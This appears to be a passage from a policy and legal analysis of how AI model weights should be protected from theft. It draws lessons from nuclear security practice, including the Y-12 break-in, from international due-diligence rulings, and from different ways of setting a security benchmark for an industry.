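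The IAEA advises states to consider a design basis threat for the theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could release a lot of radiation. The most dangerous sites may therefore have more freedom than less dangerous ones to choose their controls, as long as they can show that their defences work. Showing this requires more money and expertise from both the regulator and the operator than a checklist does.

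Suppose the threat is six armed attackers with help from an employee. Fences and a vault would delay them for ten minutes after the first alarm, and the guards need seven minutes to arrive in force, so the plan works with three minutes to spare. But if a camera is broken and the guards take another five minutes to check whether the alarm is real, they arrive two minutes too late. A plan that a regulator rightly approved can therefore fail because of poor maintenance.

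### Who makes each decision

The four decisions in every security standard are spread across the international, national and site levels.

| Decision | International | National | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers to stop | A duty to base protection on the threat, and a blank model | The design basis threat | Attack scenarios based on that threat |
| Which controls to use | Principles, recommendations and binding levels for international transport | Required measures, or a required result | The design in the security plan |
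| Who checks | Visiting experts, if the state invites them | The regulator, which approves the plan and inspects the site | Its own tests and quality checks |
| What follows a failure | Notice to other states, help with recovery and possible legal disputes | Sanctions on the operator and prosecution of the thief | Its emergency plan |

A nuclear operator can choose little beyond its controls, and the regulator can reject its plan for those. An AI developer in California chooses both its controls and which attackers to defend against, without needing anyone's approval.

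Nuclear security standards are still self-set at the national level, because each government chooses which attackers its own sites must be able to defeat. This keeps the least careful operator in a country from setting the standard there, but the least careful government can still set a low one for its own sites.

### The Y-12 break-in

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for the US nuclear weapons programme. Early on 28 July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. They did not get inside, but they defaced the outside and hammered on the wall before a guard confronted them.

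The Convention does not cover Y-12 because the site's material is for military use, so the break-in is evidence about detailed national rules rather than the international benchmark. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and was reputed to be one of the most secure in the country.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the site. Its Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to the alarms. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call and noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender.

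The rules covered details as small as the type of lens on a camera. Guards were supposed to assess alarms with fixed cameras, since an intruder might watch a moving camera and dodge it. But the fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. A guard instead used a movable camera, which showed the intruders cutting the fence, but he didn't notice them.

Several decisions had made such a failure more likely:

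- Y-12 did not classify cameras as critical equipment, so their repair could wait. A similar plant in Texas did, and the department required work on critical repairs to start within 24 hours.
- Routine tests checked only whether a device was sending a signal, not whether all its functions worked. One function that was out of order would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.
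- One contractor managed the cameras and alarms while another supplied the guards.
- Guards were not told which equipment was broken when they started a shift.

The findings on federal oversight matter most for AI developers. Federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but said they could not order repairs as long as the contractor had a temporary substitute, such as a guard sent to look. One official said they had been told not to evaluate how the contractors worked. In their quarterly reports, the officials relied on the contractors' own assessments and rated security highly. Before the break-in, senior officials considered Y-12 one of the best sites in the weapons complex.

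The inspector general recommended regular in-depth reviews of the contractors' performance and checks on the accuracy of their reports. An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake. An auditor might confirm that a developer has intrusion-detection software without asking whether anyone responds to its alerts, just as Y-12's tests confirmed only that a camera was sending a picture.

Testing can also fail if guards see the test in advance. In 2004 the DOE Office of Inspector General found that two Y-12 guards had seen computer simulations of four attack scenarios before an exercise. After the 2012 break-in, it reported that an inspector had found a copy of a security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before some of the guards were due to take it, and that the inspectors had to rewrite the test.

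Three years later, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without meeting a requirement to integrate its security systems. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, a commentary by the US watchdog group POGO, quotes this finding.

### Three criticisms of the international system

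#### Threat descriptions are secret and differ between countries

The IAEA advises states to treat a design basis threat as sensitive information, and the Convention does not require them to disclose anything that would endanger their security. After a theft, another country might therefore be unable to find out how many attackers the site had prepared for.

Secrecy has a good justification, since an attacker who knew that a site had planned for six people could bring ten. Differences can also be reasonable, because armed groups are a greater danger in some countries than in others. As a partial solution, Bunn and colleagues proposed that states plan for every capability and tactic that attackers have used in their own country or nearby, as well as plausible new ones, and share threat information that is not sensitive.

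AI security is more open in this respect. The EU Code gives the size and budget of the outside attackers that developers must plan for, and RAND has published a description of attackers at every level. A court could judge a developer's defences against either description, although the Code leaves states out of its minimum list of attackers.

#### The recommendations do not bind

A state can ignore INFCIRC/225 without breaking the Convention, as long as its system is still "appropriate". Even following the guidance fully would leave gaps. Bunn and colleagues noted that the fifth revision mentions insider threats but does not call for comprehensive programmes to counter them, and does not recommend reducing civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium. They called for a sixth revision that would also make continuous improvement a core principle.

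More than 30 states have promised to "meet the intent" of the IAEA's recommendations and to host periodic reviews by foreign experts. Some agreements between supplier and customer countries make the recommendations, published as INFCIRC/225, binding for the material supplied. The IAEA says that the vast majority of its members use its security guidance in their national rules. A tribunal could reasonably treat such wide use as evidence of what a careful government does, even though the guidance is voluntary.

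#### No international body can inspect security as of right

Under the Convention, responsibility for protection "rests entirely" with each state. The IAEA sends international experts to compare a country's laws and sites with IAEA guidance, but only if the country asks. It carried out 85 of these reviews between 1996 and 2019. Bunn and colleagues, writing around 2020, found that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had asked for one in the previous five years. Just five had published any results from recent reviews: Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Sweden.

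Trade provides some of the missing pressure to guard nuclear material well. The United States sends experts to review security on site in connection with its exports of nuclear material, and the main supplier countries have agreed to make adequate security a condition of supply. A customer can refuse such a visit, but may then not get the material. This gives exporters leverage over their customers, but it puts no pressure on countries that produce their own material or on the exporters themselves.

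### What carries over to model weights

The design basis threat is the best feature to copy. A government could use its intelligence to tell developers, in confidence, which attackers to expect. This would fill the largest gap in the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which clearly commits the company to withstanding a targeted operation by a capable state.

The threshold between the operator's and the state's responsibilities would be just as useful. RAND expected that developers would need government help to reach its highest level, SL5. If a government announced that developers must stop attackers up to SL4 and that it would lead the defense against stronger ones, a court could judge the developer and the government separately. A developer robbed by ordinary criminals would have no excuse, while a government that had offered no help against foreign intelligence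 services would have to explain why.

Approval before operation would also work for AI. A regulator could review a developer's security plan before training starts, when there are no weights to steal. The EU Code, by contrast, lets a model reach the market before officials have read how its developer protects it. Surprise mock attacks and keeping less material to guard would also suit both fields. More than 20 countries have agreed not to use highly enriched uranium in new civilian facilities, and a developer could similarly keep fewer copies of its weights.

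Other features depend on the material being physical. If a laboratory should have 6 kilograms of plutonium and finds only 5.8, it knows something is wrong, even if no alarm went off. But a developer with 12 registered copies of a model still has all 12 after a thief copies one, so counting them again cannot reveal the theft. The EU Code's register of copies still helps a developer know what to guard.

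When states recover stolen plutonium, the thief no longer has it, but police who seize a stolen weights file cannot know whether the thief has other copies. The duty to warn other countries would still help them prepare for attacks that use the model.

Nuclear sites also have the advantage that a thief must be physically present. The IAEA considers it very unlikely that a cyberattack alone would be enough to remove nuclear material, though it could disable alarms or help armed intruders. A cyberattack alone may be enough to steal model weights, so fences and guards protect a data centre less than they protect a uranium store. For weights, the closest equivalent to a thick vault door is the hardware limit on outgoing data in the SL5 Task Force's draft.

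The table of categories is the hardest feature to reproduce, because there is no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. The table's quantities have not changed since 1979, and the 2005 amendment altered only two footnotes. For models, US state laws use the number of computing operations in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing. The same weights can also become more dangerous after training if someone finds a better way to use them.

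Government-set hazard levels would therefore have to rely on tests of what a model can do. Officials would need to decide who runs the tests and repeat them as methods improved. If developers tested their own models, a company could lower its security requirements by testing less thoroughly, which an operator with a kilogram of plutonium cannot do.

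## How international tribunals have judged a state's own standard

In five international rulings from 1872 to 2025, tribunals left governments free to choose most of their methods but never let a government's own rules settle whether it had been diligent. The rulings help show how far a government accused of letting its companies endanger other countries can defend itself by saying that it followed its own laws, or that the companies had promised to be careful.

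Two of the five rulings decided disputes and bound the countries involved. The other three are advisory opinions, which are not binding but which later courts often follow. None concerns model weights, so a tribunal could apply them to weights only by analogy.

### The *Alabama* and the defence of weak laws

During the American Civil War, shipbuilders in Liverpool built the *Alabama*. Two other ships from Britain equipped and armed it near Terceira, in the Azores. It fought for the Confederacy and reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels. The United States blamed Britain, a neutral country, for letting the ship leave. In 1871 the two governments agreed by treaty to send this and similar claims to five arbitrators.

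The treaty required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its territory from arming a ship that it had reasonable grounds to believe would attack a friendly country. In *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, the Tribunal of Arbitration held that diligence must be "in exact proportion to the risks" that a failure would create for the countries at war. American diplomats had warned Britain while the *Alabama* was being built, but the order to detain it came too late to carry out.

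Britain argued that its law gave it too little power to act. The arbitrators replied that a government cannot excuse a lack of diligence by pleading "insufficiency of the legal means of action", which means that a government lacking the powers it needs must obtain them.

A court in Nassau had acquitted another ship, later called the *Florida*, but the arbitrators still held Britain responsible for that ship. By the same reasoning, a domestic court's finding that an AI developer had obeyed the law would not prove that the developer's government was diligent.

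The arbitrators held Britain responsible for only some of the ships. The *Shenandoah* had left London as a merchant vessel, and they found Britain at fault only after the ship recruited men in Melbourne. They cleared Britain entirely over six other ships. For the remaining losses, they awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold.

The award is a problem for any government that has no law on weight security. After a damaging theft, the United States could not defend itself simply by saying that Congress had never passed a binding standard. However, Britain had accepted the treaty's rules before the arbitration began, and no treaty sets comparable rules for model weights.

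### A pulp mill and an outside benchmark

Argentina accused Uruguay of letting companies build pulp mills on their shared river without proper consultation or protection against pollution. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2010), the main court of the United Nations, held that suitable rules are not enough for due diligence. A government must also enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance" and oversee private operators, for example by monitoring their activities (para. 197).

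Uruguay lost on one point because it had not properly informed the two countries' joint river commission. The companies had given the commission some information, but the court held that this could not replace the government's own duty to inform it. By the same reasoning, a government would struggle to argue that developers' published frameworks relieve it of the need to look into weight security.

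The ICJ judged the mill's technology against the *Reference Document on Best Available Techniques in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, a European guide to good industry practice that neither Uruguay nor the company had written. The court therefore did not have to rely on Uruguay's opinion of its own permit.

The court rejected Argentina's pollution claim against Uruguay. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quoted its finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a failure of diligence. A country complaining about stolen weights would find such evidence even harder to get, because Argentina could test the water in a river it shared, while a foreign government cannot inspect a developer's servers and may see only what the developer publishes.

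A government's failure to assess the risks at all would be easier to prove. The court held at paragraph 204 that a government is not diligent if it plans work that could harm a shared river and does not first assess the likely effects. Paragraph 205 leaves the content of that assessment largely to each country. By analogy, a government that had never examined how its developers guard their weights would be in a weak position, even if it had good reasons for light regulation.

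### Why a contract cannot replace a law

Companies that want to mine the seabed beyond national waters need a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a sponsoring government. The Authority's council asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what that government must do. The tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011), which directly addresses governments that rely on a company's promises.

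The chamber held at paragraphs 223 to 226 that a sponsoring state cannot meet its duty just by signing an agreement with the company, because the treaty on the law of the sea calls for laws, regulations and administrative measures. Outsiders also cannot enforce such an agreement against the state, and they may never see it, which makes it hard to verify that the state has done its part.

A government that relied only on developers' voluntary frameworks would face the same objections. California's SB 53 partly answers them, because it makes the frameworks public and enforceable. A tribunal might accept that it is the right kind of law and still ask whether it was strict enough.

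The ruling leaves policy decisions to the sponsoring government (paragraph 227), and the chamber declined to recommend particular measures. However, the government does not have "absolute discretion", and its measures must be "reasonably appropriate" and not arbitrary (paragraphs 228 to 230). It must also keep them under review so that they meet current standards (paragraph 222).

The diligence required also depends on the risk and on the date. In paragraph 117, the chamber said that riskier work calls for stricter measures, so extracting minerals requires more care than looking for them. It also said that measures may stop being good enough as knowledge improves. The Authority's older rules, for example, had required the best technology available to the company, while newer rules for a different kind of mineral required "best environmental practices". In paragraph 136, the chamber took this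 change as a sign that governments now accepted the higher standard in general.

For weights, this would mean that a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems needs better security than an ordinary chatbot. Protection that was reasonable for the leading models of 2023 might be careless for those of 2026.

The chamber applied the same basic duty to rich and poor sponsoring states. At paragraph 159, it explained that companies from rich countries might otherwise set up subsidiaries in poorer ones to get lighter regulation, creating sponsoring states "of convenience". An AI developer could similarly move its weights to a data centre in a country with lighter regulation. Seabed mining has a common minimum, since the chamber said at paragraphs 240 and 241 that national laws must be at least as strict as the international rules, but no international body sets such a minimum for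 weights.

### How free countries are to set their own climate targets

The climate opinions are the closest parallel to self-set security standards. Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides how much to cut its emissions and submits a new plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years.

In a May 2024 opinion on the effects of greenhouse gases on the sea, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) said that governments should determine the necessary measures "objectively", taking account of the best available science, international rules and the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The measures could vary with a country's means. The tribunal described the duty as one of due diligence, but set a stringent standard because the risk of serious harm was high.

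Fourteen months later, in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the ICJ rejected the argument that the content of governments' plans was "self-defined" or a matter for their own discretion. It observed at paragraph 239 that the clause requiring a plan does not specify what the plan must contain, but does not grant unlimited freedom either. The court found the limits outside that clause, as the following table shows.

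| What the plans must do | Where the court found the limit | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Become more demanding each time | The treaty's statement that each plan "will represent a progression", supported by the general duty to prevent environmental harm | 240–241 |
| Reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" and contribute adequately to the temperature goal | The same article, read in light of the treaty's purpose | 242 |
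| Together, be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C | The temperature goal, as later decisions of the parties had clarified it | 224, 245, 249 |
| Rest on the government's utmost effort | The seriousness of the threat, which makes the standard of diligence stringent | 246 |

The argument depended heavily on the word "will". Some governments read the passage on ambition as mere encouragement, since the treaty uses "shall" for its clearest obligations. The court read the passage as a standard that countries have to meet, and added at paragraph 244 that the duties to give clear and comparable information about each plan would be meaningless if governments could promise whatever they liked.

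A government must therefore do more than hand in a document. Paragraph 208, which concerns an older climate treaty, says that a government cannot discharge a duty to adopt policies by adopting them "as a mere formality". The policies must be able to achieve their goal. Under paragraphs 252 and 253, a government need not guarantee that it will meet its target, but it must make its best efforts, including by regulating private companies.

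The opinion is much less definite about how much any one country must do. If the plans together fall short of the 1.5°C goal, the total does not show whose plan is too weak, and each government can say that others should do more. In paragraph 305, the court told countries to co-operate on concrete targets or on a method for working out each country's contribution, but it did not supply either.

IGSD's 2026 textbook supplement, *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs*, concludes that preventing climate change is not up to the "whim and discretion of States". This is right about whether governments must act, but they still have considerable freedom to decide how. The law may also develop further, since a fourth request for a climate opinion was pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in August 2026.

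SB 53 resembles the Paris system in that each large developer writes its own plan, publishes it and reviews it regularly. But it lacks the wording from which the court derived its limits. A framework does not have to become stricter or reflect the developer's highest possible ambition, and SB 53 sets no shared goal for measuring the result. In May 2025, Anthropic used its own policy to exclude more insiders from the threats its security standard covers, which would have been difficult under a rule of progression.

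Besides the treaty, the court relied on customary international law, the unwritten rules that generally bind all states. Under customary law, countries have a duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which requires them to have legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement (para. 281). On the related duty to co-operate, the court said that a government cannot escape scrutiny by presenting its effort as "an entirely voluntary contribution" (para. 306).

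The court also said, in paragraph 314, that a country that fully complies with the climate treaties has probably met most of its duties under customary law, but not necessarily all of them. The EU Code of Practice relates to Article 55 of the AI Act in much the same way.

### Where diligence gets its content

Tribunals have used five main kinds of material to decide what diligence requires. Weight security has some version of four of them.

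| Source of content | Where the rulings used it | What exists for weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | The rules on neutrality in the *Alabama* case; the Paris Agreement's terms on ambition | No treaty goal or required level of protection |
| Recognised technical standards | The guide to best techniques in *Pulp Mills*; paragraph 287 of the 2025 climate opinion | The EU Code, ETSI's baseline and RAND's security levels |
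| Science | Paragraphs 283 and 284 of the 2025 climate opinion | The International AI Safety Report and RAND's expert interviews, but little data on thefts |
| Degree of risk | The *Alabama* award; paragraph 117 of the seabed opinion; paragraph 275 of the 2025 climate opinion | Tests of dangerous capabilities, mostly by developers, with no agreed scale |
| The state's means | Paragraph 162 of the seabed opinion; paragraphs 290 to 292 of the 2025 climate opinion | Great expertise and resources in the countries with the leading developers |

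Technical standards are the most promising source of a due diligence standard. The ICJ said standards may come from "binding and non-binding norms", including recommended technical practices. A tribunal could therefore consider the EU Code, ETSI's standard or RAND's levels even if the country before it had adopted none of them.

The EU Code, ETSI's standard and RAND's lists all lack the standing of the decisions that the court used in the climate case, which nearly every country had helped to make. The EU Code is the most detailed of the three, but a country outside the EU could object that it had no part in approving the Code. ETSI's standard barely mentions weights, and RAND did not offer its lists as a standard.

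The scientific evidence is weaker for AI than for climate change. On climate, the court could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it called the best available science. The International AI Safety Report plays a similar role for AI, but the likelihood that model weights will be stolen remains uncertain.

Uncertainty about a risk does not excuse a government for doing nothing. ITLOS held at paragraph 131 of the seabed opinion that a government fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The ICJ adopted this reasoning at paragraph 294 and said at paragraph 283 that governments must actively seek the information they need. This would count against a government that had never asked its AI developers about attempted thefts of model weights.

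The court's treatment of risk is close to the Hand formula in American negligence law. Under paragraph 275, the required care rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm. A theft that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore call for strict protection even if it was unlikely. Applying this standard to AI models is difficult because tests of what a model can do are less settled than measurements of emissions.

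A country's means would matter a great deal, because only a few countries have leading developers. The United States has intelligence agencies that know which attackers to expect, so a tribunal would expect more from it than from a small country with one data centre. Under paragraph 286, governments should use technology that is "readily available", but its price may be crucial in deciding what is reasonable.

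These sources would give a tribunal a fairly clear minimum standard. It could criticise a government that let developers keep powerful models unencrypted or give most of their staff access to the weights, since the remedies are cheap and appear in several published standards. It could hardly criticise a government for not requiring RAND's SL5, which developers cannot yet meet. It is less clear whether it could criticise a government for not requiring protection against routine attacks by states.

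### A theft from Pennant

Suppose that 600 employees of Pennant, the invented developer, have access to its model weights. Criminals bribe one of them to steal the weights, then use the model to shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country. Pennant's government requires developers only to publish a security framework and follow it, and Pennant did both. The two governments agree to put the neighbour's claim before a tribunal.

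Pennant's government might say that its officials had no legal power to inspect the company's servers, but the *Alabama* arbitrators rejected that kind of excuse. If it said that Pennant had kept all its promises, the tribunal could answer that the government had to regulate the company itself, and that a law has little value if any framework satisfies it.

The state's best defence would be that it had passed a law, enforced it and reasonably chosen disclosure as a first step while evidence was limited. That defence would be far more convincing if officials had looked at Pennant's security and asked why 600 people needed access. A government that never monitored the company would struggle to show vigilance under the reasoning in *Pulp Mills*.

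To be compensated, the neighbour would have to show that the government's failure caused the damage. According to paragraph 433 of the ICJ opinion, a state can be responsible for a breach that harms nobody, but it owes compensation only for harm that the breach caused. Paragraph 436 requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the harm. A rule limiting access to 40 people might have kept this employee away from the weights, but the criminals might then have bribed one of the 40. Investigators might also be unable to prove that the attackers used Pennant's model.

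The hospitals might receive little even if Pennant was clearly at fault. Under paragraph 204 of the ITLOS opinion on seabed mining, a government that was diligent does not have to cover damages that a company cannot pay. The chamber suggested a trust fund for such cases. A similar fund for AI could compensate victims without a finding that any government had been careless, though someone would have to decide which developers or countries paid into it.

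### Whether a theft engages the duty at all

The neighbour's claim assumes that a government owes other countries a duty to prevent thefts from its developers, but the existence of that duty is open to dispute. Britain's lawyers raised the same kind of preliminary question in the *Alabama* case. *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel*, printed in The London Gazette in 1872, began by saying that a tribunal must understand the "ground, nature, and extent" of an obligation before it asks whether anyone has breached it.

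The argument for a duty starts from a 1949 ICJ ruling that a state must not knowingly allow people to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The *Alabama* award also supports it, because private builders supplied the ship and someone else used it to do the damage. Under paragraph 428 of the ICJ climate opinion, a government is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies. The neighbour would therefore not have to show that Pennant or the criminals were acting for the government.

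Theft differs from pollution because a mill pollutes a river in the course of its normal business, whereas a developer that loses its weights is a victim of crime. The thief might work from a second country and attack a third, so that the developer's country is involved only because the file was there. Its government might know that thefts were possible in general but not know about this one, which may not meet the "knowingly" requirement.

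The *Pulp Mills*, seabed and climate rulings also concern the environment, so a tribunal would have to extend them to cover computer attacks on hospitals. Governments wrote a treaty that expressly covers the theft of nuclear material, so there is no need to extend pollution law to it.

The case for a duty would be strongest if the government had received a specific warning. American diplomats warned Britain about the ship in Liverpool while there was still time to stop it, and the arbitrators gave the warning considerable weight. A government that learned of a plan to rob Pennant could likewise send a formal warning, and officials who ignored it could not easily claim they had not known. Even then, a tribunal could decide the claim only if both countries had accepted its jurisdiction.

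### Diligence and compute providers

Legal scholars have begun to apply state due diligence to "compute providers", the companies that rent out the chips and servers AI models run on. *From Compute to Coercion* is about AI-enabled influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance that put pressure on another country without amounting to a use of force. It argues that the law usually responds too late to such operations, and that governments could act earlier by regulating compute providers.

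Providers can identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and cut off access in defined cases. Under the paper's proposal, a provider's duties would depend on how serious and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, how much control it has over the infrastructure and the customer, and what means are reasonably available. The tribunals also refer to severity, likelihood and available means in their rulings, so the proposal fits existing law fairly well.

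The paper examines how governments could use regulation to carry out their own duty of diligence under international law "where applicable", which leaves open the disputed question of when that duty applies. It does not claim that providers themselves have a general duty of diligence under international law.

Such rules would be more useful after weights are stolen than before. A criminal group needs powerful hardware to run a leading model, and a provider that checked its customers might notice the group or turn it away. The rules would do little against a foreign intelligence service with its own data centres. A tribunal also could not determine from them how well the developer should have protected the weights.

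## Whether the least careful firm sets the benchmark

None of the laws and rulings described so far measures diligence by the lowest level of security in use, so under them the least careful developer does not set the industry's benchmark. A careless developer can still lower the benchmark indirectly, by giving competitors a reason to cut their security or by helping to keep stricter standards out of the law.

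How easily that happens depends on who makes the four decisions in each case.

| Case | Who names the attackers | Who chooses the controls | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The Code sets a minimum and the developer adds to it | The Code lists them, but the developer can justify substitutes | The AI Office, largely from the developer's reports | Fines or limits on market access |
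| California, New York and Illinois | The developer | The developer | Nobody regularly, except a yearly auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Penalties for breaking the developer's own framework |
| Developers' own frameworks | The developer | The developer | Mostly the developer's leadership | Nothing, unless a law makes the promise enforceable |
| ETSI and NIST | The developer | The standards body, though each user adapts them | Customers, if a contract allows it | Whatever the contract provides |
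| US data-security law | The firm, until a court decides which risks it should have foreseen | The firm, apart from some named controls for financial firms | The FTC or a court, often after a breach | Orders or damages |
| Nuclear material | The government | The operator or the regulator | The regulator | Sanctions on the operator |
| International tribunals | The government, within limits | The government, within limits | A tribunal, if both countries accept its jurisdiction | A finding of responsibility, and compensation for harm the breach caused |

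Nuclear material is the only case in which someone other than the firm specifies which attackers to defend against, reviews the defences and inspects the site. Developers that set their own standards have made different choices, so a court that wanted a single benchmark would have to derive it from those choices or look elsewhere.

### Four possible benchmarks

In a hypothetical industry of six developers with equally dangerous models, two protect their weights at level 2 on RAND's scale, three at level 3 and one at level 4. A court could set the benchmark at the lowest level in use (2), the median (3) or the highest level achieved (4).

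The court could also ignore what the six firms do and ask what level of security the risk calls for. If government experts expect foreign intelligence agencies to mount routine operations against models like these, the risk calls for level 4 on RAND's scale, the level needed to withstand such operations.

The lowest security level in use fails as a benchmark because no firm can fall below it, so no firm could ever be negligent. A developer that cut its security to level 1 would set a new lowest level and still meet the benchmark.

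If the benchmark is the typical level, the two firms at level 2 fall short. Courts often start from common practice, although Judge Hand's tugboat ruling shows that they can require more. If the benchmark is the best level achieved, all but one of the firms fall short. The "state of the art" in the EU Code's recital is close to this benchmark. If the benchmark is the level that the risk calls for, all but one again fall short in this example, but because of the risk rather than because another firm does better. This benchmark fits both the Hand formula and the international tribunals' view that care must rise with danger.

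California's SB 53 uses none of the four. It holds each developer to its own promises, so if each of the six firms promised to maintain its current security practices, the law would hold them to three different benchmarks.

### When a careless competitor arrives

A seventh developer now enters the market with an equally capable model and level 1 security. Some of the other six have competitor clauses like OpenAI's, which let a firm lower its safeguards but require it to stay more protective than the rival. Assume these clauses cover weight security and the firms meet the clauses' other conditions.

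| What happens | Levels in use | Lowest | Typical | Best | What the risk calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six firms at the start | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A seventh enters at level 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| One level-3 firm drops to 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The other level-3 firms follow | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The level-4 firm also drops to 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

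The newcomer alone does not change the median level, but it makes that level easier to lower. If a single firm then drops from 3 to 2, the median falls to 2. Without the newcomer, it would have fallen only halfway between 3 and 2.

A benchmark set at the best level achieved holds for longer, since it depends only on the most careful firm. But if that firm gives up, every firm's duty falls at once, including its own. And if it reached level 5 with unusual wealth or government help, all the others would owe level 5 whether or not they could reach it. A court would probably ask what the extra protection cost before finding them at fault, as Hand did with the radios.

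The requirement to stay ahead of the rival keeps the six original firms from dropping below level 2. If their clauses allowed them to match the newcomer, all seven firms could end up at level 1, and three of the four benchmarks would then be 1.

Only the level that the risk calls for stays the same throughout, because the newcomer's poor security does not make a theft from the other six any less harmful. That level would fall only if someone stole the newcomer's weights and posted them online, which may well happen because Level 1 protects only against amateurs. Anyone could then download an equally capable model, so stealing from the other six would add much less danger. The EU Code's exemption for weaker models rests on similar logic.

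The same reasoning applies to governments. If six countries each required their developers to meet one of these levels, a tribunal that used the lowest as the benchmark would let any country excuse itself by weakening its own law.

### What a court would need to know

A court would have to know every company's security level to find the lowest, because any firm it missed could have a lower one. It could find the typical level with less information. If it did not know the level of one of the original six firms, the median of the other five would still be 3, whichever firm was missing.

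To use the best level as the benchmark, the court needs to examine only one firm, but closely. It would have to verify that the firm's protection is at level 4, rather than rely on the firm's own description. If security had declined across the firms, the court would also need old records, because six firms now at level 2 could plausibly call level 4 unrealistic unless someone could prove that one of them had recently met it.

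A court could determine how much security the risk requires without knowing anything about how secure the firms are. It would need tests of what the model can do, intelligence about likely attackers and an estimate of the harm. Judges have none of these, and developers run most of the tests. This benchmark is therefore the most stable but the hardest for a court to work out alone, which is a good reason for an expert body to set the required level before anything goes wrong.

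A court could not yet calculate the median of actual practice, because Google DeepMind uses its own "2+" level and OpenAI's published governance framework gives no level. The argument above depends on comparable levels that not all firms have.

### Letting firms plan and checking their plans

Regulators in other fields have often let firms choose their own precautions if they plan carefully. This approach is called management-based regulation. Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend it for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, drawing on Coglianese and Lazer's 2003 account. The firm must identify its risks, write procedures to reduce them, monitor the results and keep the plan current. The regulator may read the firm's records, require outside audits or insist on approving the plan.

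Coglianese and Crum argue that this works best where firms differ too much for a uniform list, as in food processing and chemicals. They consider AI an even clearer case, since it can recommend films, screen for cancer or steer cars, and each use can go wrong in its own way.

That argument is weaker for weight security than for AI as a whole. There are only a few leading developers, and they all have to guard very large files on similar hardware against many of the same thieves. Coglianese and Crum also accept that regulators can add specific rules where the best practice is obvious. Encrypting stored weights and requiring multifactor login seem to qualify.

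Some evidence suggests that planning requirements change what firms do. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their processes and set goals for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to test whether those covered by the rules improved more than others, and found a measurable positive effect on environmental performance. Coglianese and Crum also cite research that found less foodborne illness after regulators required food companies to plan for safety.

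Researchers in the same literature advise against relying on planning alone. Coglianese and Nash supported wider use of the approach in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, but thought its results were unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to make it the mainstay of environmental protection.

It is also doubtful how far the results apply to model weights. Factories report their toxic releases to a public inventory, so a researcher can see whether pollution fell after the planning began. Nobody has a comparable count of stolen weights, so a regulator could confirm that developers were writing better plans but not that weights were being stolen less often.

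SB 53 adopts only part of the approach, because it requires a plan but lets no official reject a weak one. Coglianese and Crum suggest closer oversight of AI systems with a record of problems, such as more frequent monitoring or approval of the company's plan. SB 53 gives California no such power over a developer, even one that has already lost its weights.

### Deciding in advance or afterwards

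Lawmakers must also choose when to specify what a firm has to do. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court supplies afterwards. In this sense, "encrypt stored weights" is a rule and "take reasonable care" is a standard.

Kaplow's analysis is mainly about cost. Rules are usually more expensive to write, while standards are more expensive for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

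In a hypothetical case, an agency spends $20 million to write a detailed rule on weight security, or $2 million to write an open standard. Each of six developers then spends $1 million a year working out what the rule requires, or $3 million a year on lawyers and experts under the standard. The rule saves the developers a total of $12 million a year, which covers the extra $18 million spent writing it in 18 months. If new methods of attack make the rule obsolete after a year, the savings don't cover that extra cost.

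This calculation leaves out the harm from thefts. If the clearer rule prevented even one theft that would have done $2 billion of harm, the cost of writing it would hardly matter. But a rule that directed developers to spend money on the wrong defences could do more damage than a vague one.

Encryption and login are good subjects for rules because every developer needs both and the basic advice changes slowly. Defence against foreign intelligence agencies is better left to an open standard, at least until experts agree on what that defence requires.

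An open standard has a disadvantage in a small industry. If developers expect a court to judge what was feasible by what the industry did, each benefits when the others do little. A level set in advance removes that incentive.

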